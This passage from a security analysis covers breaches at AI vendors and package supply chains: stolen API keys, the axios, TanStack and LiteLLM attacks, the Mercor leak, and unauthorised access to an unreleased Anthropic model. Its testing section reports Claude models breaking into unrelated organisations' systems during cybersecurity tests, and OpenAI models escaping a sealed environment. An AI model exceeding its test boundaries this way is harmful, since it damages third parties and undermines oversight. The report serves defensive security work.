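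OpenRouter, a gateway that passes customers' requests to many providers, responded by removing three providers. It also stopped treating 125 endpoints, the addresses where providers offer particular models, as eligible for zero data retention. It said nobody had breached OpenRouter itself. Dragos's method is strong evidence because a thief can't use a unique planted key without obtaining the prompt that contained it, although Dragos sells security products and had an interest in a striking result. The experiment can't show how many real customers' prompts were stolen, though Dragos thinks the thieves almost certainly copied them too.

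On November 21, two days after Moore's article, the inference provider Together AI announced a leak of its own in *Security event* (2026), involving some of the prompts that customers had sent in June and July. Faisal (2026), in *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts*, reports that the company had collected the samples for software testing and kept them in a private store. One of its AI coding agents then put a credential for that store into public code, and somebody used it to download the prompts. The download included five decoy credentials that security researchers, quite possibly Dragos, had planted.

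### The trade in stolen AI keys

Attackers want AI keys partly because they can resell them. A seller loads stolen keys into an unofficial gateway, which accepts buyers' requests and forwards each one using a key that still works. Buyers pay the seller, while the provider bills the key's owner. Fireworks attributes its breach to a financially motivated group that resells access this way, according to David. 杨 cites a November 2 warning from Google and Mandiant that some companies had incurred more than $100,000 in abnormal charges in a single day.

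A thief can also use a stolen key personally or for distillation, which means sending a strong model many questions and training another model to imitate its answers. Developers look for accounts that do this and close them. Spreading the questions over many stolen keys makes them harder to detect, because each key belongs to a real customer with a history of ordinary use. Stolen keys help banned users avoid detection for the same reason.

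The breach at OpenCode, which makes a widely used coding agent, seems to have served this purpose. Its Console service lets a team share access to AI models. The team stores its OpenAI, Anthropic or Google key in the Console, which adds the key to members' requests so they never handle it. This reduces the number of people who could leak the key, but puts many teams' keys in one place.

On October 17, 2026, OpenCode confirmed that somebody had broken into the Console the night before. It told customers that the intruder had accessed a legacy system that OpenCode was shutting down, and may have obtained their stored keys. Poireault (2026), in *OpenCode Breach Could Affect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google*, quotes the company's statement that the incident was "related to a large-scale distillation attack" and affected 1.4% of Console users. OpenCode's chief executive has claimed about 13 million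 monthly users, but that figure covers the whole product, so it can't be used to calculate how many teams lost keys.

OpenCode notified Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The intruder had not needed to enter the three developers' systems. The developers could cancel the keys but did not control how OpenCode stored them. A developer is therefore also exposed through the companies its customers choose. Braintrust's customers, for example, had also given it their keys. Developers can reduce the damage by letting customers create keys with spending limits and narrow permissions. The security firm Safeguard recommended such keys to OpenCode's users and told them to check that the old keys no longer worked.

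### Two hundred customers from one break-in

In September 2026 Anthropic described an intrusion that shows how AI agents can speed up data theft from a vendor. Attackers broke into a software provider and took data belonging to roughly 200 of its customers. Anthropic suspects the attackers were affiliates of ShinyHunters and says AI agents did nearly all the work (Shao, 2026, *Anthropic report says AI agents could make more companies worth hacking*).

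In about 34 hours, the attackers extracted more than 2,100 sets of login tokens for Microsoft's cloud from more than 40 companies' environments. They set broad objectives and let Claude, Anthropic's model, write and run the scripts. When one approach failed, they told Claude to keep trying others. Anthropic says it has seen attackers use its models to find their way around corporate systems they barely understood.

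That kind of help matters because an attacker who breaks into a multi-tenant service has a one-time cost *F* for getting in and a further cost *c* for working through each customer, since customers' records and connected systems differ. If a customer's data is worth *v* to the attacker, robbing that customer is profitable only if *v* is greater than *c*. The whole operation is profitable if the sum of *v* − *c* over the robbed customers exceeds *F*.

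Suppose, with invented figures, that breaking into a vendor costs $50,000. The vendor has 200 customers. The data of 20 is worth $10,000 each, and that of the other 180 is worth $1,000 each. If a skilled person's time costs $2,000 per customer, the attacker steals only from the 20 and makes 20 × $8,000 − $50,000, or $110,000. If AI agents cut that cost to $50 per customer, it is worth stealing from all 200, and the profit rises to $320,000. Agents would also make it profitable to attack a vendor whose 200 customers all have data worth $1,000 each. The profit would be 200 × $950 − $50,000, or $140,000, while an attacker working by hand would lose money on every customer.

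Agents may also lower *F*. In another case in Anthropic's report, an attacker with a stolen developer token gained full administrative control of a company's cloud environment in roughly three hours. Defenders can also use agents to search logs and fix flaws, so agents won't always favour attackers. But a vendor that relied on being too small to interest a skilled attacker has lost some of that protection.

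Anthropic learned of these operations because the attackers used Claude. It can't see what they did by hand or with other companies' models, so its estimate of the agents' share of the work may be somewhat high. Its report also can't show how common such intrusions are, because Anthropic sees only attackers who use its models. The report covers activity that Anthropic disrupted from December 2025 to August 2026, before the break-ins at Fireworks and OpenCode. It includes a campaign that targeted roughly 30 AI companies in about four days. In an earlier campaign from the same infrastructure, the attacker ran several AI agents in parallel to investigate targets and test ways in.

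## Software packages and build pipelines

Attackers found customers' keys at Fireworks and Vercel because both companies stored them. A software package instead brings the vendor's code to the developer, so attackers can use it even if the vendor, often an unpaid volunteer, holds no data about the developer. In the spring of 2026, tampered packages reached OpenAI's machines twice in six weeks.

### How outside code gets into a build

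Suppose an engineer at an AI developer corrects a line in the company's Mac app and uploads the change to GitHub. GitHub's automation service, GitHub Actions, starts a workflow, a list of steps that the company's engineers wrote in advance and that usually runs with nobody watching. A temporary machine called a runner copies the app's source code, downloads the outside software the app needs, and then compiles, tests, signs and publishes the app.

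Some of the outside software comes as actions, which are ready-made workflow steps that other people publish on GitHub. The rest is mostly packages, which the runner downloads from public registries such as npm (for JavaScript) and PyPI (for Python). Packages depend on other packages, so a list of 20 can bring in hundreds, and the company's engineers have probably never looked at most of them.

An npm package can include a script that runs during installation, which legitimate packages use for setup. The script has the same permissions as the workflow step that installs the package, and the workflow needs credentials, such as a token for reading private code and a certificate for signing the app. Malicious code in a package can look for these in the runner's files, settings and memory. It doesn't need to exploit a flaw, because it runs as part of the build. When an engineer installs a package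 on a laptop, the script can read whatever the engineer's account can.

The malware in the TanStack packages, for example, looked for credentials for Amazon's and Google's clouds, GitHub, npm and remote servers, according to InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026). It also looked for other packages that the victim maintained and republished them with the malware added. SLSA (2026), a project that sets standards for secure builds, reported that the malware spread this way to more than 170 packages, including some from the French AI developer Mistral.

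Attackers target AI companies' tools because the machines that run them often hold keys to AI services. *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reported in August that malicious releases of LiteLLM, a free package many AI developers use, may also have exposed credentials from hundreds of thousands of build pipelines. Malicious packages can compromise a developer's other vendors, as reportedly happened to the data-labelling company Mercor.

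### The tj-actions attack of 2025

In March 2025 attackers tampered with tj-actions/changed-files, a GitHub action that lists the files a code change affects. More than 23,000 code repositories used it, according to *GitHub Actions Supply Chain Attack*, a Unit 42 investigation by Gil, Hahami and colleagues.

The attackers reached tj-actions through smaller projects. Starting in November 2024, they exploited a workflow at SpotBugs, a bug-finding tool, and moved from there to reviewdog, whose code tj-actions used indirectly. When a tj-actions workflow ran the reviewdog code that the attackers had altered, it leaked a token that let them change tj-actions itself.

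Most workflows refer to an action by a tag, a label such as "v3" that the action's owner can move to a different version of the code. The attackers moved all of the action's tags to their own code. Every workflow that used a tag ran this code the next time it started, even though nobody had edited the workflow. The code searched the runner's memory for credentials and printed them in the workflow's log, which anyone can read if the project is public.

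The US cybersecurity agency CISA's alert *Supply Chain Compromise of Third-Party GitHub Action, CVE-2025-30066* (2025) lists access keys, GitHub and npm tokens and private encryption keys among the secrets at risk. The security company Endor Labs estimated that 218 repositories had exposed secrets (The Hacker News, 2025), which is under 1% of those that used the action. Many of the others probably did not run it before researchers reported the compromise on March 14. Unit 42 found that the attackers had first targeted one of Coinbase's open-source projects but could not use the secrets they found there.

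### OpenAI and the axios package

The axios package, which programs use to send web requests, typically gets more than 100 million downloads a week. On March 31, 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of it after deceiving its lead maintainer.

*Axios Supply-Chain Attack* (Solar Designer, 2026) quotes a post in which the maintainer described the deception. For about two weeks, the attackers posed as the founder of a real company. They invited the maintainer to a convincing Slack workspace with what appeared to be fake staff profiles, and then to a video call. During the call, a message said that something on the maintainer's computer was out of date. The maintainer installed the update, which gave the attackers control of the computer and the credentials for publishing axios.

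The attackers added their own package to axios's dependencies. *North Korea-Nexus Threat Actor Compromises Widely Used Axios NPM Package* (Larsen, Lenz and colleagues, 2026) reports that this package's install script downloaded a backdoor for Windows, macOS or Linux and then tried to erase its traces. The backdoor contacted the attackers every 60 seconds for instructions. Google attributes the attack to a North Korea-linked group usually motivated by money.

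Outsiders noticed within about 40 minutes and reported the problem on the project's GitHub page, but the attackers used the maintainer's account to delete the reports. According to Datadog Security Labs, a second maintainer lacked the permissions to lock out that account and contacted npm directly. The malicious versions disappeared from npm at 03:15 UTC, just under three hours after the first one appeared.

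In that time, a workflow that OpenAI used to sign its Mac apps downloaded and ran version 1.14.1 of Axios. OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026), published on April 10, says the workflow had access to the signing certificate for ChatGPT's desktop app, the Atlas browser and two versions of the coding tool Codex. It also had the credentials for notarization, in which Apple checks an app and records its approval.

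OpenAI concluded that the malware had probably not taken the certificate, but replaced it anyway. It based this conclusion on when the malicious code ran, when the workflow received the certificate and the order of the steps. A forensics firm helped with the investigation, but the published reasoning is OpenAI's own and leaves out the exact times, so outsiders cannot check it.

OpenAI reviewed everything notarized with the old certificate and found nothing unexpected. It also stopped new notarizations with that certificate, so macOS would block a fake app signed with it unless the user overrode the warning. OpenAI could therefore wait until May 8 to revoke the certificate, which gave Mac users four weeks to update before the old apps might stop working.

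OpenAI blamed a misconfigured workflow. The workflow referenced an action by a floating tag, which can move to newer code, and set no minimum age for new packages. The tj-actions attack had shown the danger of such tags a year earlier.

### Two employee devices and TanStack

OpenAI was still extending its new protections when attackers compromised TanStack, a family of packages for building websites. On May 10, an attacker proposed a harmless-looking change to the project. A misconfigured workflow ran the proposed code with the project's own permissions, and the code hid malicious files in a cache of downloads that several workflows shared.

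The next day, the maintainers accepted unrelated changes, and the workflow that publishes new versions loaded the poisoned cache. The attacker's code took a temporary publishing token from the runner's memory. It published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages in six minutes.

At OpenAI, the malware reached two employees' devices. According to the company, the malware got into a limited set of source code repositories the two employees could open and took a small number of credentials, but no code. The repositories also contained the signing certificates for OpenAI's apps. OpenAI isolated the devices, replaced all credentials in the affected repositories and temporarily restricted code releases. It said it had found no misuse of the stolen credentials.

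OpenAI announced the incident on May 13, five days after the deadline for the previous certificate change, and gave Mac users until June 12 to update again. After the axios attack, it had begun to roll out a minimum age for packages, along with software that checks where packages come from. The two devices did not yet have these settings, which OpenAI says would have blocked the download. Companies roll out such settings in stages because a mistake can stop engineers from working, but malware can still infect machines that don't have them yet.

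Both investigations depended on OpenAI's own machines and logs. After the Mixpanel breach, OpenAI had to wait for the vendor's copy of the stolen data, while after TanStack it could examine the two devices itself and publish its findings in two days. But it couldn't simply drop the vendor, because apps still need code that sends web requests, and a replacement package could be poisoned the same way.

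Attackers stole code from the charting company Grafana Labs in May as a result of the same TanStack attack. Grafana Labs' *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026) says that the company replaced the leaked credentials on May 11 but missed one. Three days later, somebody used it to copy all of Grafana's repositories. The company learned of this on May 16 from a ransom demand, which it did not pay. Mandiant checked Grafana's logs and found no evidence that anyone had tampered with the code users receive.

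### Fixing versions by hash

A hash is a short string calculated from a file or a version of some code, and nobody can practically make different code with the same hash. A workflow that names an action by its hash gets exactly that code, even if an attacker later moves the tags. Naming the action by its hash would have protected users of tj-actions.

A lockfile records the exact version, and usually the hash, of every package an app uses, including packages that other packages bring in. If OpenAI's signing workflow had installed only the versions in a lockfile that listed axios 1.14.0, it would not have installed the malicious 1.14.1.

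*An Empirical Study of Complexity, Heterogeneity, and Compliance of GitHub Actions Workflows* (2025) found that only 6.3% of 382 sampled GitHub workflows named even one action by its hash. Tags are easier to read and bring in improvements automatically. A hash fixes the version of only the action it names, which may itself call another action by tag.

Hashes also become outdated, and many teams leave replacing them to a bot such as GitHub's Dependabot, which proposes a change whenever a new version comes out. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida et al., 2026) cites earlier research in which more than half of Dependabot schedules checked for updates daily, and other automated tools accepted about 8% of its proposals. A team that checks daily and accepts updates automatically could specify an exact version of every package and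 still install a malicious release within a day.

### Waiting before an update

With a minimum release age, the software ignores any version younger than, say, a day or a week. During that time, somebody may find malware in the release and remove it. The table shows how this would have worked in four attacks.

| Attack | How long before detection or removal | Would a one-day wait have helped? |
|---|---|---|
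| tj-actions, March 2025 | Detected within about four days | No, the attackers altered existing versions |
| axios, March 2026 | Removed after about three hours | Yes |
| TanStack, May 2026 | Detected within about 20 minutes | Yes |
| LiteLLM, October 2026 | Removed after about two hours | Yes |

Waiting longer before installing new package versions would catch more attacks. According to *Package managers need to cool down* (2026), eight of the ten attacks examined had windows of opportunity of less than a week. Many companies don't wait at all. Datadog Security Labs found that half of organisations had used a package version within a day of its release.

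JFrog's *Recently published NPM packages may be blocked for 24 hours* says that recent versions of Yarn and pnpm, two programs for installing npm packages, wait one day by default before installing a new release. The official npm program has the setting, but it is off by default. Tanaka and colleagues studied 1,462 popular projects that use Dependabot and found that 135 had adopted its waiting period in the ten months after GitHub introduced it. Most of the 135 chose seven days.

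Critics quoted by Socket, a company that scans packages for malware, object that skilled attackers can wait too, by hiding code that does nothing for the first month. Attackers can do this, but their malware may then be discovered before it has stolen anything. *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* objects instead that people who wait rely on others to install new releases first and find the problems. If everyone waited, fewer problems might be found.

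The evidence for a waiting period before adopting new releases is mixed. Outside researchers and security companies spotted both the axios and the TanStack malware, and they can examine new releases without using them in a product. But TanStack acknowledged that the malware in its packages might have gone unnoticed much longer if it hadn't accidentally broken the project's tests. Automatic scanners also look mainly for known signs of malware, so a waiting period gives defenders time but doesn't guarantee that they will detect an attack.

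### When waiting is dangerous

Delaying an update is dangerous when it fixes a flaw that attackers are already using, as was the case with the flaw in Metabase, the reporting tool. A company that ran its own copy and applied a strict seven-day waiting rule to the fix would have stayed exposed for another week. Publishing a fix can also increase the risk for those who wait, because attackers can compare the old code with the new to find the flaw.

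The blog greg.heffner.live recommends installing fixes for flaws under attack immediately and delaying routine updates. It notes that the common tools already let security fixes skip the delay. In pnpm, engineers can also turn off the delay for an urgent patch or exempt packages they trust.

Exempting security fixes from the delay works only if somebody recognises them, and maintainers sometimes fix flaws without announcing them. An attacker could also describe a malicious release as an urgent fix to avoid the delay, so an engineer should confirm the flaw from a separate source, such as a published security advisory, before overriding the rule. For a package that runs only inside the build and is never exposed to the internet, waiting a few days is usually less risky than installing a new release immediately.

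A developer with many products also has to know where it uses the flawed package. Otherwise, finding the package may take longer than the waiting period.

### Checking where a package came from

Provenance is a signed record of which source code and build system produced a package. The axios attackers published their versions with a stolen account instead of through the project's usual build system. A provenance check could have rejected those versions if axios's normal releases carried such records and the check required them.

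Checking npm's provenance records would not have stopped the malicious TanStack packages. They had valid signatures and came from the right repository and workflow, because the attacker's code was running inside that workflow. According to SLSA, npm's records meet the second level of its standard, which covers where a build took place. The third level also requires isolation, so that one build can't plant files in another's cache or reach the key that signs the records. A build system with that isolation would have blocked the cache poisoning used in the TanStack attack.

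Of the protections OpenAI was rolling out in May, the minimum package age was therefore the most likely to have stopped this download. Provenance checks alone would probably have allowed it. TanStack could also have used a warning sign that SLSA suggests, which is a package published by a failed workflow run. The runs that published the malicious packages failed, so an alert for this would have gone off within minutes.

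### Credentials that expire

The axios attacker used a long-lived publishing token, according to United Nations University, so the maintainer's multi-factor login gave no protection. Many projects now have their workflow request a token that lasts only minutes. This would have removed the long-lived token as an easy target, although an attacker in control of the maintainer's computer might have found another way to publish.

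Expiry helps most when a stolen credential lies unused. A credential that Grafana missed still worked after three days, and the company now has a service that issues each job a short-lived credential with narrow permissions. Expiry doesn't help when an attacker uses the credential immediately, as at TanStack, where the malware used a temporary token during the run that created it.

According to *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026), LiteLLM accidentally published a key in May 2026; it removed the file but never cancelled the key. In October, an attacker used the key to take control of LiteLLM's code and publish a malicious version, which users downloaded about 49,000 times. Within four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon credentials to see which AI models they gave access to.

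### Keeping the signing key apart

A developer can split a workflow like OpenAI's in two. One machine, without access to the signing certificate, fetches the outside code and builds the app. It passes the finished app to a separate service that installs no outside packages and only does the signing. With this split, malicious code in axios could have run on the first machine without reaching the certificate, and OpenAI would not have had to rely on the timing of the steps to protect it.

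Separate signing would also have kept certificates out of the source repositories that the TanStack malware reached. The signing key can be stored in a hardware device that signs files on request but never releases the key. Malware on an employee's computer might still request a signature, but only while it had access, and the signing service's log would record the request. OpenAI could then have cut off that access without making every Mac user update.

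A valid signature does not guarantee that an app is safe, however. If a poisoned package alters the app during the build, the signing service signs the altered version, and customers' computers accept it. OpenAI says it checked its published apps after both incidents and found no unauthorised changes.

SLSA recommends having an independent party build the same source code on its own machines and comparing the results. This works only if the build produces identical files each time, and many builds do not. The comparison can reveal tampering in the developer's pipeline, like that at TanStack, but if both builds download the same poisoned package, the results will match.

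## Data-labelling contractors and testing partners

Unlike people who write software packages, data-labelling firms and testing partners need to know what a developer is researching, because they are hired to work on unfinished models. Labelling firms recruit people to write and grade the tasks that models train on, and testing partners look for flaws and dangerous abilities before release. In the spring of 2026, attackers copied data from Mercor, a labelling firm that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had used. Around the same time, a private online group used an Anthropic model that the company had withheld from the public.

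### What the work requires

Training models in fields such as law and medicine relies partly on practitioners' judgment, and a developer may need tax lawyers one month and radiologists the next. Mercor finds these experts for developers. Mercor (2026) says it has nearly five million experts, and TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach* cites the company as saying it pays out more than $2 million a day.

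Suppose a developer wants its model to answer questions about cross-border tax. A tax lawyer receives instructions on what to ask and how hard to make it, then writes a question and a rubric, a list of grading rules. The rubric might give three points for finding the right treaty and two for applying it to the right year, and deduct two for an invented court case. An answer that finds the treaty but uses the wrong year scores 3 out of 5. A second model can apply the rubric to thousands of attempts, and the training program adjusts the first model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

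The lawyer may also compare answers from two versions of the model, one of them unreleased. By the end of the project, the labelling firm may hold the instructions, questions, rubrics and model outputs. The instructions show which skills the developer is working on, and the outputs show where its model fails. A rival would probably get the most out of the questions and rubrics, because it could train its own model on them without paying the lawyer.

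The firm also holds information about the lawyer, possibly including identity documents and recorded interviews, because it has to check that the lawyer is qualified and pay the right person. It also issues accounts for the tools the project uses. These can include Slack, Notion and the database service Airtable, according to TechInformed's *Mercor confirms security incident tied to compromised LiteLLM packages*, and Mercor uses Okta for logins. A developer's task instructions could therefore be stored with vendors the developer did not choose.

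Staff who change jobs can take a customer's information with them. In September 2025 Scale AI, a labelling firm backed by Meta, sued Mercor, which had hired one of Scale's former executives. Scale alleged that he had taken more than 100 confidential files to Mercor, some about Scale's plans for a major customer, according to Axios' *Scale AI sues rival "unicorn" Mercor* (2025).

Testing partners mostly need access to the model itself. Developers often give them a version with reduced safeguards, since a test of the protected version would partly measure the safeguards. They therefore hold accounts or API keys for unreleased models, along with the tests and transcripts of what the model did. In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic says it uses such partners because they offer more varied scenarios than it could build alone and because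 their assessments are independent.

### The Mercor breach

The attackers reached Mercor in March 2026 through LiteLLM, the free package that connects programs to AI services. This was seven months before the separate LiteLLM attack described earlier. A group called TeamPCP had tampered with Trivy, a security scanner, and used it to steal a LiteLLM maintainer's credentials, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026). The group then published two malicious versions of LiteLLM. One ran whenever any Python program started on the machine, even if that program didn't use LiteLLM. Both collected cloud keys, database passwords and other credentials and sent them to the attackers.

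The malicious versions were available for only about 40 minutes, but Mercor's *Notice of Data Breach* (2026), filed in Massachusetts, says the intruder had access to some of the company's systems from March 24 to 30 and downloaded data. The Next Web dates the malicious release to March 27 and TechInformed dates it to March 24. Only the earlier date fits the access period in the notice.

The extortion gang Lapsus$ claimed to have taken about four terabytes of data from Mercor. The Next Web, drawing on court filings and the hackers' claims, lists 939 gigabytes of source code, a 211-gigabyte user database and roughly three terabytes of interview videos and identity documents. In *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*, Nolan (2026) reported that Lapsus$ had published samples that appeared to include Slack data, internal tickets and two videos of contractors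 talking to Mercor's AI systems. She added that it was unclear how the gang had obtained the data, though security researchers thought TeamPCP had begun working with Lapsus$.

Mercor finished its investigation in June with Mandiant's help. It said only a "very limited subset" of its experts had sensitive information affected, and that it had no evidence of fraud. A class action filed on April 1 put the number of people exposed at more than 40,000. Both could be accurate, because 40,000 is 0.8% of five million. Mercor's public statement does not include the number of people affected or the amount of data taken.

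Mercor emailed its experts about the incident in early April, but did not tell those affected what the intruder had taken until late June, almost three months after the theft. It offered them two years of credit monitoring, though a contractor whose Social Security number has leaked may have to watch for fraud for much longer.

The bigger question for the developers is whether the thieves got their training methods. The Next Web, citing a Wired report, said the breach may have exposed how the developers select data, label it and train on it. Mercor says the effect on customer information was very limited because many customers run the work on their own platforms. In that arrangement, the tax lawyer would log in to the developer's site, and the questions and rubrics would stay there. Some customers may not work this way, however, and Mercor gave its detailed findings to each customer privately.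 None of the four developers appears to have published them.

Screenshots taken while people work could also put a developer's tasks in a contractor's files, even if the developer keeps those tasks on its own platform. Bindley (2026), in *Workers sue $10 billion AI startup for collecting and exposing personal data*, counted at least seven class actions against Mercor, which allege that the breach exposed screenshots of workers' computers, recorded job interviews and facial data. Plaintiffs also say that Mercor monitored those computers and shared the data with clients, according to PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach*. Mercor disputes the lawsuits' claims.

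The developers responded in different ways. The table combines April reports, Meta's later decision as reported in Teiss' *AI recruitment startup Mercor says March data breach exposed client information*, and the customers named in Dina's (2026) *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune*.

| Developer | In April 2026 | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | Paused its work with Mercor indefinitely | Ended the work after a security review |
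| OpenAI | Continued its projects while checking whether its training data had leaked, and said user data was not involved | Still a customer in July |
| Anthropic | Had made no public comment | Still a customer in July |
| Google | Was reportedly assessing its exposure | Still a customer in July |

In June Mercor said that "all frontier labs" had increased their work with it in recent months. This appears to conflict with Meta's departure, unless Mercor doesn't count Meta as a frontier lab. By July Mercor was telling investors it could raise money at a $20 billion valuation, twice its October valuation. A developer that leaves Mercor usually has to give another labelling firm the same kind of access or hire the experts itself, which may be why three of the four stayed.

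### The Mythos Preview access

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. It limited access to about a dozen launch partners and more than 40 other organisations, so they could fix their software before attackers had a similar model. On April 21, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had gained access on the day of the announcement and had used the model regularly since. Bloomberg relied on documents and one unnamed person, and received screenshots and a live demonstration.

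A group on Discord looked for unreleased AI models, and one member worked for a contractor of Anthropic. According to Hackread's *Discord-Linked Group Accessed Anthropic’s Claude Mythos AI in Vendor Breach* (2026), the group exploited shared accounts and API keys belonging to vendors that did penetration testing, which means attacking a system, with its owner's permission, to find weaknesses. It then guessed Claude Mythos's online address from how Anthropic had named the addresses of earlier models.

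A guessed address should not be enough to use a model, because the server should check that the credential sent with each request is valid for that model. So the contractor's accounts may have worked for any model whose address the user knew, or they may already have had permission to use Mythos Preview. Anthropic has not said which. A list of permitted models for each account would have stopped the group only in the first case.

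Published accounts differ in some details. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* says the group learned Anthropic's naming formats from the Mercor leak. Hackread mentions only familiarity with those formats, which a contractor might have picked up at work. Tom's Hardware also describes a worker who got in using ordinary online research tools and then let colleagues in, but it doesn't mention shared accounts. Both outlets were mostly retelling Bloomberg's report, so their agreement on other points is not independent confirmation. The link to Mercor is plausible but unconfirmed.

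Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments" and had no evidence that the activity had gone beyond that environment or affected its own systems. Jungco (2026), in *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI*, noted on April 22 that the investigation was still open and the vendor unnamed. Anthropic does not appear to have published an outcome since, and its long post on security in August did not mention the episode. It is unclear whether Anthropic's monitoring had detected the group before Bloomberg contacted the company.

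The group reportedly used the model for harmless jobs such as building simple websites. Tom's Hardware says the group did so to avoid attracting Anthropic's attention. Hackread reports that the group may also have had access to other unreleased Anthropic models, but nobody has confirmed this.

As far as anyone has reported, the group could use Mythos Preview but never had its weights. The group sent prompts to a server, so Anthropic could look for its requests in the logs and end the access by cancelling the accounts. Neither step would work against stolen weights. Access without the weights can still do harm if a model is good at breaking into computers. An attacker could find flaws in other people's software in two weeks and would still know about them after losing access.

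### Irregular's test machines

The company Irregular builds cybersecurity tests for AI developers. In a typical test, the model has to break into a practice machine and find a hidden piece of text. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that some of the machines in Irregular's tests had been connected to the internet by mistake. Anthropic had told its models that they had no internet access, and it blames the discrepancy on a misunderstanding between the two companies. Several Claude models broke into the systems of real organisations that had nothing to do with the tests.

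Anthropic started looking for such cases after OpenAI disclosed on July 21 that its models had got out of a test environment. It searched 141,006 test runs and found three incidents. In September, it added a fourth, from January 2026, which the first search had missed. All four happened in tests built by the same partner. The connection had therefore existed for at least six months before either company noticed, and the two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach in July had not detected anything either.

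Anthropic says the tests ran on separate machines with no access to its sensitive systems or its customers' data. Anthropic's own exposure was small, and most of the damage fell on organisations that had no contract with Anthropic or Irregular. Anthropic says both companies could have checked the network connections before testing and read the logs more thoroughly. An Irregular spokesperson said the company was still conducting its own investigation and appreciated Anthropic's transparency, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing*.

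Irregular also works for developers other than Anthropic. In August, Ofonagoro (2026) reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta AI Breaches Shared the Same Testing Vendor* that incidents at the three developers involved one testing firm. This doesn't show that the incidents had the same cause. According to Anthropic, OpenAI's models escaped from a sealed environment through a previously unknown flaw, while Irregular's machines had an open connection. But when several developers use the same few specialists, one wrong setting in a test can affect all of them, much as the theft at Mercor worried four developers.

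### Outside testing and exposure

The main objection to keeping unreleased models entirely in-house after these incidents is that outside testing is itself a safety measure. A developer has a commercial reason to conclude that its model is ready for release, and its staff may share blind spots with the people who trained it. Anthropic says in *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* that testers from the US and British governments "materially improved the security of our systems". Testing after release would avoid the secrecy problem, but it would find dangerous abilities only once the public had access to them.

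Each additional partner makes a leak more likely. If each of *n* organisations independently has a probability *p* of leaking its access in a year, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With 50 organisations and a hypothetical *p* of 2%, that is about 64%. Cutting *p* to 1% lowers it to about 40%, while keeping *p* at 2% and cutting the number of organisations to five lowers it to about 10%. Most organisations with early access to Mythos Preview were using it to find flaws in their own software, so a developer could limit that group without losing its independent safety testers.

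Anthropic tried a pause and then set conditions. It stopped its cybersecurity tests on July 23, and by August 31 it had let outside partners resume, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). It asked every organisation that tests pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards to follow these rules:

- Run tests in a sealed environment whose only outside connection is to the model, and keep the API keys outside that environment.
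- Check the seal before every test, including by asking the model to try to get out under close supervision.
- Tell the model which targets are allowed, as an instruction rather than a description of the environment.
- Monitor each run as it happens, and stop it and alert a person if the model goes out of bounds.

The first two rules would probably have caught the mistake in Irregular's tests. They make some more work for outside testers but still let them design the tests and judge the results. They don't suit every test, though. On August 4, the UK AI Security Institute reported another incident, which came from a test where it had deliberately given a Claude model internet access. For tests that need the internet, Anthropic says it will work out with the tester whether they can reliably stop a model that goes out of bounds.

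These rules would have done much less about the Mythos Preview access, which involved people sharing credentials. Individual accounts would help more. If every tester has a separate login with a second factor, a list of permitted models and an expiry date, the developer can see whose account is in use and close it without cutting off a whole firm. A contractor could still let friends use the account, but only in the contractor's name. Testers would have little extra work beyond some administration when staff change. Anthropic said in August that it was preparing rules for partners with access to Claude Mythos 5, a later model that also runs without cyber safeguards.

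A stricter option is for testers to work on machines that the developer runs. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* criticised the practice of restricting access through vendors' environments instead of technical controls. On its own machines, a developer can set the login rules and watch for unusual use. But testers might not be able to use their own tools, and the developer could see the tests before the results came in. It might then train on them, even by accident, which would inflate later results. Testers who have to ask permission for each step are also less independent.

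By contrast, Anthropic has given METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, wide access to transcripts to investigate the incidents in the tests. The investigation will last at least eight weeks, and Anthropic's staff may share confidential information with METR. An attacker who broke into METR's accounts might therefore learn more than one who broke into an ordinary testing firm's. Anthropic accepted that risk to get an outside judgment on its own mistakes, and gave the access to a single organisation for a set period.

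Labelling firms don't have to be independent of the developer, so the developer can require labellers to work on its own platform, with individual accounts, without making their work less useful. The developer has to pay to build and run the platform, and Mercor says many of its customers already use their own platforms.

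## What vendor access could reveal about users, internal research and model weights

When labellers work on the developer's own platform, the instructions and rubrics stay off the labelling firm's machines. Other vendors still hold a lot of the developer's data, and how much an attacker could gain from them depends on which asset the attacker wants and how many more steps it would take to reach it.

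### Counting steps

Cursor's losses through Fireworks show how access to one system can lead to others. The attacker used the stolen key to access Cursor's agent records, then credentials found there to access its staff's SaaS tools, and then another credential to access the extension marketplace's cache. Cursor says the attacker never entered the separate system it uses to ship its own code, presumably because none of the stolen credentials worked there.

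Each step from a vendor toward a more valuable system takes an attacker time and gives the defender another chance to notice. But the attacker can try every credential found along the way and needs only one that works. Cloudflare found 104 of its tokens in one batch of stolen support cases. If each had an independent 1% chance of leading further in (an invented figure), the chance that at least one did would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁴, or about 65%. An asset three steps away is therefore much safer if the systems in between contain few credentials.

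### Names, habits and conversations

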